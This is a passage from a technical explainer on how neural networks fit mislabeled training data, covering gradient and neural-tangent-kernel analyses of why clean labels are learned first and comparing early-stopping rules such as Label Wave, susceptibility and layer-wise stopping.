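At a noise rate of 40%, $\alpha_t$ starts at 2/3, and the network begins to train as if all its labels were correct, but with steps a fifth the size. Under the same assumption, and with small steps, the loss on the clean examples falls at every step while the loss on the mislabeled ones rises. In an infinitely wide network, $\alpha_t$ also grows steadily, so the clean majority gradually loses its advantage. In the 100-picture example, $\alpha_t$ rises from 2/3 to 1 as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

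This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the mislabeled examples pull the network in exactly the opposite direction to the clean ones, but more weakly. Under this assumption, the clean examples decide the direction of every step. The researchers justify it by noting that $\nabla h$ barely changes during training in very wide networks, but in practical networks, which are narrower, it does change. Exact opposition would also rule out memorization, because the network could not fit a wrong label without unlearning the clean ones. The account therefore explains the early-learning phase and the loss of the clean majority's advantage, but not the memorization that follows.

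One experiment tested this picture on a network with two hidden layers of 512 units that learned to tell the digits 7 and 9 apart. Its accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 50% toward zero, as expected if it was learning the true classes. The ratio of the clean to the mislabeled gradients fell from about 1.5 to about 1 by the time the test error reached its minimum, after which the network began to fit the wrong labels. The paper gives the noise rate as 40% in the main text and 30% in the appendix. A starting ratio of 1.5 fits 40%, since 30% would give 2.3.

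When there are more than two classes, each class score acts as its own two-way classifier. With ten classes, an untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.1. A correctly labeled cat then pulls the cat score up with a force of 0.9, and a mislabeled cat pushes it down with a force of 0.1. At a noise rate of 40%, there are 1.5 clean cats for every mislabeled one, so the total upward pull is $9 \times 1.5 = 13.5$ times the downward push. The mislabeled cats also pull up the scores of the classes named on their labels, but symmetric noise spreads this pull over nine classes.

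Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin saw the same pattern in a small convolutional network trained on all ten MNIST digits with 30% label noise, and in a nine-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 40%. Gradients from correctly labeled examples dominated for most of the early stage, but less and less until test error reached its minimum. On the digits 7 and 9, the pattern held for networks with 32 to 2,048 units per layer. Test error also fell and then rose for kernel machines, which are linear classifiers applied to a fixed transformation of the input, and this is consistent with the theorem for linear classifiers.

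### A network that learns its own features

Very wide networks whose gradients keep their directions are convenient for proofs, but unlike practical networks, they mostly do not develop new features during training. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, analyzed a two-layer convolutional network that does develop features and is small enough to follow step by step.

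Each input consists of two patches. One is the signal, a fixed vector $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. The other is a vector $\xi_i$ of random numbers, different for every example and unrelated to its class, like an arbitrary background behind an object. Han and colleagues call this second patch "noise", but "random patch" is a clearer name because the patch has nothing to do with label noise. They then flip the labels of each class with a fixed probability below one half.

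The network applies a set of filters to both patches. Half of the filters add to the score of one class and half to that of the other. After any number of steps of gradient descent, the weights $w$ of a filter have the form

$$w = w_0 \pm \gamma\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}$$

where $w_0$ is the random starting value and the sign depends on the class that the filter supports. The signal coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much the filter has learned of the pattern that all the examples share. The noise coefficient $\rho_i$ measures how much it has stored of the random patch of example $i$.

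Many examples contribute to $\gamma$, but only example $i$ contributes to $\rho_i$. Clean examples increase $\gamma$ and mislabeled ones decrease it, each in proportion to its residual. In this network with hidden units, $\gamma$ corresponds to the shared weight in the 100-picture example and $\rho_i$ to the individual weight.

Han and colleagues show that the score in favor of an example's given label is close to $\gamma + \rho_i$ if the label is correct and close to $\rho_i - \gamma$ if it is wrong, with both coefficients averaged over filters. Both terms therefore raise the score of a correctly labeled example. The network reproduces a wrong label only if it has memorized that example's random patch more strongly than it has learned the shared signal.

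Which coefficient leads depends on

$$n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{n\,\|\mu\|^2}{\sigma^2 d}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random numbers and $d$ the size of a patch. The signal-to-noise ratio SNR compares the length of the signal with the typical length of a random patch. The factor $n$ is there because all the examples share the signal, much as the number of pictures determined how fast the shared weight moved. The analysis requires this quantity to stay of constant size as $n$ and $d$ grow. The signal can then lead at first, and the random patches can still catch up.

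Training then goes through two stages. At the end of the first, $\gamma$ is larger than every $\rho_i$, so the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabeled ones, and its test error is close to zero. In the second stage, the clean examples have small residuals and contribute little to the updates, while the mislabeled ones continue to influence them. $\gamma$ no longer rises steadily and can shrink. By the time the training loss is close to zero, $\rho_i$ has overtaken $\gamma$ for a fixed share of the examples, all of them mislabeled, and the network reproduces their wrong labels. Its test error is then at least half the smaller of the two flip probabilities. When no labels are wrong, the same network fits all the examples and still has a low test error at the end of training.

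The bound on the final test error depends on the unusual choice to build each test input with a random patch copied from the training set, with fresh random numbers added. Han and colleagues chose this to imitate backgrounds that recur in real data but are unrelated to the class. A network that has stored a patch together with a wrong label will make mistakes when the patch returns. If the test patches were entirely new, they would have almost nothing in common with the stored ones in so many dimensions, and the bound would not follow. The first stage and the later fitting of the wrong labels do not depend on this choice.

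The researchers checked the two stages on artificial data with 100 examples, patches of 2,000 numbers, a signal of length 20 and 10% of the labels flipped. These settings give $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 20$. The update rules imply that the signal coefficient should at first grow about eight times as fast as the coefficient of any one random patch. It did lead at first, and accuracy on the wrong labels dropped to zero. Later, the coefficients for the random patches of mislabeled examples overtook it, and that accuracy rose. The theorem requires patches considerably longer than $n^2$ numbers, which is 10,000 here, so it doesn't cover this run either.

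Han and colleagues trained a VGG network to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 photos, with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the wrong labels first dropped and then climbed to 100%, and runs at other flip rates gave a similar curve. A second network, trained on the correct labels, improved steadily on both the training and test sets.

They also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, on some of the mislabeled pictures. After epochs 1 and 41, the important pixels traced recognizable shapes such as wings and the outlines of cars. After epochs 81 and 121, they were scattered and included parts of the background. These maps are suggestive, but they show selected pictures and their interpretation is subjective. The accuracy curves confirm the order of fitting in a deep network but not the mechanism, because a VGG network has no coefficient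 that separates signal from background.

### Assumptions behind the analyses

All three analyses rely on most labels being correct. Each considers mainly two classes and keeps the noise rate below 50%. If 60 of the 100 pictures had wrong labels, the net pull would be $100\,(0.4-p)$, which is −10 at the start, and the network would learn to label cats as dogs and dogs as cats. With ten classes and symmetric noise, the requirement is weaker because the correct label only has to be more common than each wrong one.

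These analyses also assume that the examples of a class share something that affects the weights from the first steps. In the linear theorem, this is the vector $v$, combined with a small spread. For Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin, it is the similarity of gradients within a class, and for Han and colleagues, it is a signal strong enough for the number of examples. Han and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier analysis of the same kind of network, in which $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ shrinks toward zero. In that setting, the random patches dominate from the beginning, and the network fits wrong labels in the same stage as correct ones.

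A perfectly regular rule can also give a linear classifier no initial signal. Suppose the class depends on whether two features have the same sign, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. Half of the clean examples in each class then push the first feature's weight up, and the other half push it down. The same happens with the second feature, so the clean majority has no net effect on either weight.

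Finally, an example's chance of being mislabeled must depend only on its true class. In all three analyses, chance alone decides which examples of a class get wrong labels, so the mislabeled pictures have nothing else in common. Suppose instead that the 20 mislabeled cats are exactly the blurred ones and the 20 mislabeled dogs are exactly the ones photographed at night. The network now has one weight for blurred cats and another for dogs at night. Twenty pictures pull on each of these weights with a total force of 10 at the start, equal to the net pull on the shared weight. The pull on the shared weight then weakens as the clean pictures become easier to classify, so the weights for the errors overtake it within the first steps. The network fits these wrong labels almost immediately and never goes through a phase of recognizing the blurred cats as cats.

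Human labeling errors are partly of this kind, and Han and colleagues list such errors among the cases that their analysis does not cover.

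## Why fitting individual wrong labels takes longer

The clean majority determines the direction the weights first move in. How long the network then takes to fit a single wrong label depends on how strongly its outputs respond to changes in the weights. The Jacobian from the gradient formula contains these responses. For a network with one output, it is a table $J$ with one row per training example and one column per weight.

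### Errors shrink at different speeds

Suppose there are two classes, labeled +1 and −1, and training minimizes the squared loss, which is half the sum of the squared residuals. Let $r$ be the list of residuals (output minus label) for all $n$ training examples. The gradient of the loss is $J^\top r$, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta J^\top r$. A small change in the weights changes the outputs by $J$ times that change. The residuals after the step are therefore

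$$r_{t+1} = r_t - \eta\,JJ^\top r_t = (I-\eta H)\,r_t, \qquad H = JJ^\top$$

$H$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its entry $H_{ij}$ measures how much a step on example $j$ changes the output for example $i$, and it is large when the network responds similarly to the two examples.

An eigenvector of $H$ is a pattern of errors across the training set that each step shrinks without changing its shape. If its eigenvalue is $\lambda$, each step multiplies that part of the error by $1-\eta\lambda$. When $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1, 0.5% of the error remains after 50 steps. When $\eta\lambda$ is 0.001, 95% remains, and reaching 0.5% takes about 5,300 steps. A larger step size cannot remove this difference, because training diverges when $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2 for the largest eigenvalue.

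Two similar inputs are enough to show which errors are slow. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, write the matrix for this case, up to scale, as

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Equal errors on both inputs have the eigenvalue $1+c$, and opposite errors have $1-c$. In a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, inputs 3 degrees apart give a $c$ of about 0.99, so the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01. The network learns quickly what the two inputs have in common and takes about 200 times as long to tell them apart.

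Suppose ten such pictures all belong to class +1, but one is mislabeled −1. The eigenvalue is 9.91 for an equal error on all ten and 0.01 for any pattern of errors that adds up to zero. The labels average 0.8, and subtracting this average leaves 0.2 for each clean picture and −1.8 for the mislabeled one. These remainders add up to zero, so their eigenvalue is 0.01. With $\eta = 0.1$ and outputs that start at zero, training proceeds as follows.

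| Step | Output for a clean picture | Output for the mislabeled picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 588 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | −0.99 |

The network assigns the mislabeled picture to its true class for 587 steps, and only then begins to reproduce the wrong label.

### Correct labels lie along large eigenvalues

Real training sets contain thousands of pictures of varying similarity, so experiments are needed to show whether their labels behave like those in the example. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, computed how much of a label vector lies along each eigenvector. True labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. Gradient descent also fitted the true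 labels faster. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) explains in the same way why a network fits correct labels before false ones.

Random labels are slow to fit because they are spread evenly over all the error patterns, and very few of those patterns have large eigenvalues. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak computed the Jacobian of a network with about 270,000 weights on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes and automobiles in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019). Only 10 to 20 of its singular values were larger than a tenth of the top one, both before and after training. The eigenvalues of $H$ are the squares of these singular values, so at most about 20 of the 10,000 error patterns shrink at more than a hundredth of the fastest rate. Labels spread evenly over all 10,000 patterns would have only 0.2% of their squared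 length along those 20.

Marreddy and Liu measured the relation in more detail in a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Apart from the top few eigenvalues, the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector was roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue, so an eigenvalue ten times smaller came with a squared component about a hundred times smaller. This held throughout training. They explain it by the fact that similar inputs usually have similar labels. Small eigenvalues arise from near-identical inputs, which rarely have labels of opposite sign when the labels are correct but often do when wrong labels are scattered among them.

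Part of the label noise also lies along directions with large eigenvalues. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels in a group of similar pictures is wrong, the average label falls from 1 to $1-2\varepsilon$, which is the 0.8 in the example. The network learns this part quickly, but the clean majority outweighs it. The network has to learn the rest of the noise picture by picture.

### The early-stopping theorem

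Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved a guarantee based on this reasoning. In their model of the data, every input has length 1 and lies within $r$ of one of $m$ cluster centers. The clusters are roughly equal in size, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true class. One class can consist of several clusters, so the model covers rules that no linear classifier can represent. The class labels are numbers between −1 and 1, at least $\delta$ apart.

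In each cluster, up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels may then be wrong. The theorem does not assume the errors are random, so an adversary may choose which examples to mislabel and how before training starts, as long as no cluster exceeds the limit. The limit is $\varepsilon \le \delta/8$, or 25% for two classes labeled −1 and +1. With ten evenly spaced classes, $\delta$ is 2/9 and the limit falls below 3%. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak leave finding a limit that does not shrink with the number of classes to future work.

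The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, and gradient descent on the squared loss trains only the weights into that layer. The theorem requires tight clusters with distinct centers. When the centers are well separated, the number of hidden units it requires is between $m^2$ and $m^4$, up to constants, however many training examples there are.

After at most on the order of $m$ steps, the output for every input within $r$ of a center is closest to the label of that input's true class. This includes the mislabeled training examples, so the retained fraction is 100%. Until then, the weights stay within a distance on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ of their starting values. The proof splits the residual into the error relative to the true labels, which lies along directions where the Jacobian has large singular values, and the corruption, which lies mostly along directions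 where they are small.

A second set of results concerns how far a network's weights must move to fit wrong labels. To give two inputs at most $r$ apart outputs that differ by $\delta$, the network must amplify a small difference into a large one. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved that its weights must then be at least on the order of $\delta/r$ away from their random start. In a cluster of inputs scattered at random around a center, the required distance also grows with the square root of the number of wrong labels.

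In the ten-picture example, fitting the wrong label takes longer because the weights must move farther, in smaller steps. Moving the outputs by an amount $a$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ requires the weights to move at least $a/\sqrt{\lambda}$. They must move about 0.8 to learn the shared 0.8, but about 19 to fit the wrong label. The first step along the eigenvector with the small eigenvalue covers only about 0.019, and at that pace fitting the wrong label would take about 1,000 steps.

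Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak trained a small convolutional network on 3,000 MNIST digits and found that, as predicted, it moved further from its starting weights when they corrupted more of the labels. In a simulation of the clustered model with 400 inputs and about 15% wrong labels, the network classified well within the first few iterations and overfitted later.

If the inputs in each cluster are identical, the network must give them the same output, so it never fits the wrong labels and early stopping is unnecessary. Otherwise, the theorem's stopping time depends on the cluster centers. Nobody knows these for real photographs, so practical stopping rules need other information.

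### Wide networks and networks that learn features

The formula for the shrinking error assumes a fixed Jacobian, which is a good approximation for very wide networks if the step size is small and the weights stay near their starting values. The sufficient width depends on the proof. In Marreddy and Liu's proof for a network with two hidden layers, it grows with the sixteenth power of $1/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, so halving $\lambda_{\min}$ raises the width about 65,000-fold. The proof by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak requires far fewer units because the network only has to separate the clusters, but the weights must still stay near their starting values.

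In their two-stage analysis, Han and colleagues let the Jacobian change as the network learns new features. They still find that the network memorizes wrong labels late in training and that its test error then rises.

The last part of this account may not hold for larger networks. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures of 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs, all correctly labeled, and 1,400 automobiles labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. The networks had roughly 1, 10 or 100 weights per training picture. In the smaller and shallower ones, accuracy on new cats and dogs declined as the network fitted the automobiles. The larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their best accuracy only after fitting every random label, and it hardly declined afterwards. The researchers saw the same behavior when they randomized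 the labels of some cats and dogs instead.

So a network can memorize wrong labels late in training and lose little test accuracy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also found this in a kernel model, in which $H$ is fixed by construction. When the eigenvalues for fitting individual labels are large enough relative to those for the shared rule, test error keeps falling until the model has fitted all the training labels. Test accuracy in that model depends on how much fitting each label changes the predictions for other inputs, not on how slowly the model fits the wrong labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not claim that deep networks arrive at such a spectrum, and they leave open what produces the behavior.

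### What is simple depends on the architecture

The matrix $H$ depends on both the network and the data. A pattern of labels that lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues for one architecture can lie along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues for another, so whether a pattern is simple depends on the network.

Jingling Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) examined this in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, using a notion of alignment. (Mingchen Li, who led the 2019 study, is a different researcher.) A network is well aligned with a function if its parts can learn the corresponding parts of the function from few examples. They expected a network aligned with the true rule to withstand wrong labels, and one aligned with the noise to suffer from them.

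In one test, researchers colored a single pixel pink in each CIFAR-10 picture and let its position determine the class. A multilayer perceptron, which has separate weights for every pixel, learned this rule from far fewer examples than a convolutional network, although both reached 100% accuracy with enough data. The researchers then replaced some labels with the class of the original photograph, such as cat or truck. This instance-dependent noise has a pattern that convolutional networks are good at learning. The table gives test accuracy after ordinary training.

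| Share of labels replaced | Multilayer perceptron | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 68.1% |
| 75% | 60.2% | 27.0% |
| 90% | 31.1% | 13.2% |

The convolutional network lost accuracy much sooner, because for this network the wrong labels contained an easier rule than the right ones.

A similar test used graph networks, which compute a number from a set of connected nodes. The true label was the largest feature value of any node, and the wrong label was the largest number of neighbors of any node. At high noise rates, all the networks had large test errors. To see what the networks had learned, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear model on their hidden features, using a small set of clean labels. The linear model cut the test error by factors of about 10 and 1,000 for two architectures suited to the true rule, but it barely helped for an architecture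 suited to counting neighbors.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 classes, the convolutional networks' hidden features were more useful than the perceptron's at most noise rates. The convolutional networks also gained more from DivideMix, a training method that treats examples with doubtful labels as unlabeled. When half of the labels were random, DivideMix raised the accuracy of an 18-layer residual network from 58.5% to 94.4%, but the perceptron's only from 41.0% to 55.2%. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's finding may not extend to this heavier noise, since the residual network, which is large and had fitted all its labels, reached only 58.5% without DivideMix.

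These networks trained until they fitted nearly every label, so the comparison shows how much of the true pattern survives memorization but does not directly measure which labels a network fits first. Final accuracy can also mislead. With 80% random labels, the perceptron finished at 32.5% on CIFAR-10, ahead of the residual network at 27.3%, whose architecture suits photographs better.

### Gradients spread out during memorization

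If each scattered wrong label requires its own change to the weights, the gradients should point in more separate directions while a network memorizes. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, tested this on the last layer of several image networks. For each training example they computed the gradient of the loss for that layer's weights and subtracted the average gradient. They then measured how the remaining variation was distributed over directions. If $p_k$ is the share of the variation along direction $k$, the effective rank is

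$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Variation split evenly over 30 directions has an effective rank of 30. If 90% lies along one direction and 10% along another, the effective rank is about 1.4. Unlike $H$, these gradients include the residuals, so their effective rank changes as the network fits its labels.

In their main experiment, Bathula and Joshi trained an 18-layer residual network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, half of them with wrong labels drawn from the other nine classes. They measured the gradients on 4,096 of these pictures. The effective rank of the gradients rose as the network moved from learning shared patterns to fitting individual labels, peaked at epoch 52 on average, and fell after the network had fitted the wrong labels. The peak was higher when a larger share of the labels was wrong.

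| Noise rate | Peak effective rank (average of three runs) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28.9 |
| 20% | 62.7 |
| 30% | 70.4 |
| 40% | 79.0 |
| 50% | 87.9 |
| 60% | 97.1 |

To find the examples responsible, the researchers removed one example at a time and recomputed the rank at its peak. Among the 100 examples whose removal lowered the rank most, 95% had wrong labels, compared with about half of all examples. The share was lower, at 69%, for a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. On the "worst" set of human labels for CIFAR-10, where about 40% of labels are wrong, the share was 94%.

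Difficult clean pictures might have produced the same result, so Bathula and Joshi compared mislabeled examples that the network had already memorized with the correctly labeled examples that had the highest losses. The average effect on the rank was 0.075 for the memorized examples, 0.005 for ordinary clean ones, and slightly negative for the difficult clean ones. High loss is an imperfect sign of difficulty, as the researchers acknowledge, but the comparison makes it unlikely that the measure only picks out hard pictures.

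The rise in rank is consistent with the eigenvalue account but tests only part of it. It shows that wrong labels add directions to the gradients of the last layer, but not how fast the network learns along each one. An example's effect on the rank is also a poor general test for a wrong label. On the human labels, a randomly chosen mislabeled example scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Bathula and Joshi did not generate class-dependent noise, in which many errors share a direction and the rank might rise less.

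## Early stopping and how to choose the moment

Networks fit most wrong labels later than shared patterns, so the simplest defense is to stop training in between, which is called early stopping. The theorem of Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak guarantees that a good stopping point exists for clustered data, but for real photographs one has to find it by watching the training run.

### With a clean validation set

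The standard procedure needs a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training whose labels someone has checked. After every epoch, the program measures accuracy on these examples and saves a copy of the weights if the accuracy is a new high. If a set number of epochs, called the patience, goes by without a new high, training ends and the program returns the saved copy. With a patience of 10 and a peak at epoch 5, training runs until epoch 15 and the program returns the weights from epoch 5.

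In the MNIST runs of Baygorrea and Gomes, test accuracy was higher at the best epoch than at the last by 12 percentage points with 20% label noise and by 66 points with 80%, but by only 0.1 with clean labels. They used the test set to find the best epoch, so these figures are the most that any stopping rule could have gained in those runs.

The training loss is a poor substitute for validation accuracy because it keeps falling while the network memorizes. Baygorrea and Gomes tried stopping at the first epoch where the training loss had fallen by less than 1% over the previous five epochs. The epoch this rule chose was also at least 12 points worse than the best one.

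### What a noisy validation set can show

Many projects have no clean validation set, because checking labels is the expense that they were trying to avoid. They can still hold out part of the noisy data. Suppose a classifier gets a share $A$ of new pictures right, and the validation labels have symmetric noise with noise rate $\varepsilon$ over $K$ classes. A correct prediction matches the given label with probability $1-\varepsilon$. A wrong prediction matches it with probability $\varepsilon/(K-1)$, when the wrong label happens to be the class that the network predicted. The expected accuracy on the noisy labels is therefore

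$$A(1-\varepsilon) + (1-A)\frac{\varepsilon}{K-1} = \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1} + A\left(1-\frac{K\varepsilon}{K-1}\right)$$

The factor after $A$ is positive whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $(K-1)/K$, which is 90% for ten classes. Below that threshold, a network with a higher true accuracy also has a higher expected accuracy on the noisy labels, so we can use the noisy set to rank the epochs correctly. This holds only for pictures that the network did not train on, because it can memorize the labels of those it did.

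Heavy noise makes it harder to rank epochs by their accuracy on noisy validation labels. At 40% noise with ten classes, networks with true accuracies of 80% and 90% should score 48.9% and 54.4% on the noisy labels. At 80% noise, they should score 17.8% and 18.9%. With 5,000 validation pictures, the standard error of each score is about 0.7 points at 40% noise and 0.5 at 80%, so chance could easily hide the difference at 80%. Comparing epochs on the same pictures removes only some of this error.

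Class-dependent noise can also reverse the ranking. Take the invented matrix from the first section, in which 38% of cats are labeled "dog", 38% of dogs are labeled "cat", and trucks are almost always labeled correctly. Suppose one network mistakes 30% of cats for dogs and 30% of dogs for cats, while another mistakes 25% of cats and 25% of dogs for trucks. Both classify every truck correctly. The first has a true accuracy of 80% and the second 83.3%, but on the noisy labels the first scores 67.6% and the second only 62.3%. The first scores higher because the labelers also confused cats with dogs, so its mistakes often match the wrong labels. A perfect classifier would still score highest, at 72%, but real training doesn't produce one at any epoch.

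### Tracking changes in predictions

A held-out set also leaves fewer pictures for training. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) proposed a stopping rule called Label Wave that doesn't need one.

The input is the class that the network predicts for each training picture after every epoch. The rule counts how many of these predictions differ from those of the previous epoch:

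$$PC_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\,t} \neq \hat{y}_i^{\,t-1}\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}_i^{\,t}$ is the predicted class of picture $i$ after epoch $t$. To smooth out random variation, the program averages this count over the last few epochs. It saves the weights whenever the average reaches a new low and stops training after a set number of checks without another.

The rule relies on a pattern that Yuan and colleagues observed in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. At first, the network's predictions settled down while test error fell. When the network began to fit the wrong labels, its predictions for many other pictures changed too. After the epoch with the lowest test error, it had misclassified more than half of the clean training pictures at least once in the last eight epochs, so it was forgetting pictures it had already learned. Later, the predictions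 settled again as the network came to reproduce individual labels. The number of changed predictions therefore falls, rises and falls again, and its first low point comes close to the epoch with the lowest test error.

Label Wave chose weights nearly as good as those from the best epoch. On CIFAR-10, their test accuracy was 0.25 to 0.93 points lower with symmetric noise of 20% to 80%, and 0.15 to 0.88 points lower with instance-dependent noise at the same rates. The difference was below half a point on the "worst" set of human labels for CIFAR-10 and on Clothing1M. These differences are not exact, since for two training settings the reported accuracy of the chosen weights is higher than that of the best epoch, which cannot happen within the same runs.

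Yuan and colleagues also compared Label Wave with ordinary early stopping on held-out data. The table gives test accuracy for plain cross-entropy training with 40% symmetric noise.

| Dataset | 5% held out | 10% held out | 20% held out | 30% held out | Label Wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 79.9% | 78.9% | 77.4% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.7% | 48.4% | 46.0% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

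A larger held-out set identifies the best epoch more reliably but leaves fewer pictures for training, and in these runs the loss of training pictures mattered more. Label Wave beats a 5% held-out set by only about 1.3 points on either dataset, so someone who already has a few thousand checked labels gains little from using it.

Label Wave needs a stage in which fitting wrong labels disturbs other predictions. Yuan and colleagues say that it does not apply when few or no labels are wrong, or when strong regularization prevents this stage, and that early stopping may not be needed in those cases. Finding the best epoch also doesn't help much if accuracy is low even then, as at 80% instance-dependent noise, where the best accuracy during training was 20.6%.

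Yuan's doctoral thesis, *Robust and Efficient Training of Deep Neural Networks via Principled Stopping Strategies* (2026), treats the onset of forgetting across the training set as the general signal for when to stop. It also applies stopping to individual examples, reducing each one's influence on training once the network has learned it well enough.

### A signal that follows confidence instead of memorization

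Baygorrea and Gomes tested another rule that needs no clean labels. For each training picture, they multiplied two numbers between 0 and 1, both computed from the network's class probabilities. One measures how uncertain the prediction is, and the other measures how far the probabilities are from being equal. The product, called statistical complexity, is zero both when every class has the same probability and when one class has all of it. The rule stops training at the epoch where the average complexity over all training pictures is highest.

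Before the main experiments, Baygorrea and Gomes predicted that this rule would beat both training to the end and waiting for the loss to level off. It did, by 16 points on average, but they call this test lenient because the two alternatives did so badly. Against established rules, including their own version of Label Wave and noisy validation, it kept up only when the noise rate was 40% or lower.

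| Noise rate | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch at which the rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| 40% | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 19.8 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 31.8 |

At 60% and 80% noise, the average complexity peaked when the network gave its top class an average probability of about 0.6. Under heavy noise, the network became this confident only after it had started memorizing. A rule that finds the right epoch at one noise rate can therefore be far off at another, and users usually do not know their noise rate.

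### Susceptibility to random labels

Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, started from the observation that good networks are slow to learn a false label. They took two copies of GoogLeNet, an image network. One, trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels, got 95.4% of the test pictures right, and the other, trained with 50% label noise, got 58.4% right. They then trained each on a single new picture of a deer labeled "cat". The first took 99 steps to predict "cat", and the second took 2.

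They turned this into a measure called susceptibility. The input is one small batch of pictures, either unlabeled ones or training pictures without their labels, to which the program gives random labels. After each epoch, the program computes the loss on this batch, takes a single training step on it, and computes the loss again. The step happens on a side copy of the weights, so the random labels never affect the real training. Susceptibility is the average drop in loss up to epoch $t$:

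$$\zeta(t) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\left[\tilde{\Phi}(W_\tau)-\tilde{\Phi}(\tilde{W}_{\tau+1})\right]$$

where $\tilde{\Phi}$ is the loss on the random batch, $W_\tau$ the weights after epoch $\tau$, and $\tilde{W}_{\tau+1}$ the weights after the extra step. A large drop means that the network easily takes on arbitrary labels.

To choose between networks, Forouzesh and colleagues discard those with high susceptibility and, among the rest, prefer those with high training accuracy. Both criteria are necessary because a network that has learned almost nothing may also have low susceptibility, and one that has memorized everything has high training accuracy.

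On CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility had a correlation of 0.884 with accuracy on the wrong labels across many architectures. Networks selected using susceptibility averaged 76.2% test accuracy, against 77.9% for networks selected with knowledge of the true labels. The first group's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so a single network could be considerably better or worse. Susceptibility $\zeta(t)$ also reacts slowly when memorization begins, because it averages over all epochs so far. It therefore seems better suited to ruling out networks that have memorized a lot than to finding the best epoch of one run.

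Forouzesh and colleagues support the measure with a proof for wide two-layer networks trained first on partly random labels and then on a set with only random labels. The more random labels the first set contains, the lower the loss on the second set after a given number of steps.

### Stopping layers at different times

All of these rules stop the whole network at once. Bai, Yang and colleagues (*Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, 2021) tested whether wrong labels affect all layers equally. They trained a ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-10 labels for various numbers of epochs, froze the layers up to a chosen depth, and trained new layers in place of the rest on clean labels. The final accuracy measured how useful the frozen layers still were. Layers close to the output peaked after fewer epochs than earlier layers and deteriorated more with further training.

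Their method, progressive early stopping, therefore trains earlier layers for longer. On CIFAR-10 it works in three steps:

1. Train the whole network for 25 epochs and freeze all but its last block and output layer.
2. Reset these remaining layers to random weights, train them for 7 epochs, and freeze the last block.
3. Reset the output layer and train it for 5 epochs.

The table compares this method with ordinary early stopping. It also lists the accuracy that Bai and colleagues report for standard cross-entropy training.

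| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary early stopping | Layer-wise stopping | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 82.6% | 85.9% | 84.0% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 70.8% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Pair-flip, 45% | 60.6% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Instance-dependent, 20% | 84.4% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Instance-dependent, 40% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 77.0% |

Layer-wise stopping beat ordinary early stopping by 2 to 5 points in every row. It beat standard training by at most 1.9 points, and did slightly worse than standard training with pair-flip noise. The standard-training figures look too high for networks that had finished memorizing. At 50% noise, the residual network of Li, Zhang and colleagues ended 17 points below the 75.5% given here, so that figure may come from a better epoch than the last. If so, the method barely improves on the best epoch of an ordinary run. Bai and colleagues report much higher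 accuracies elsewhere, such as 87.5% at 50% symmetric noise, but these include further training on selected examples.

### Stopping and then resuming

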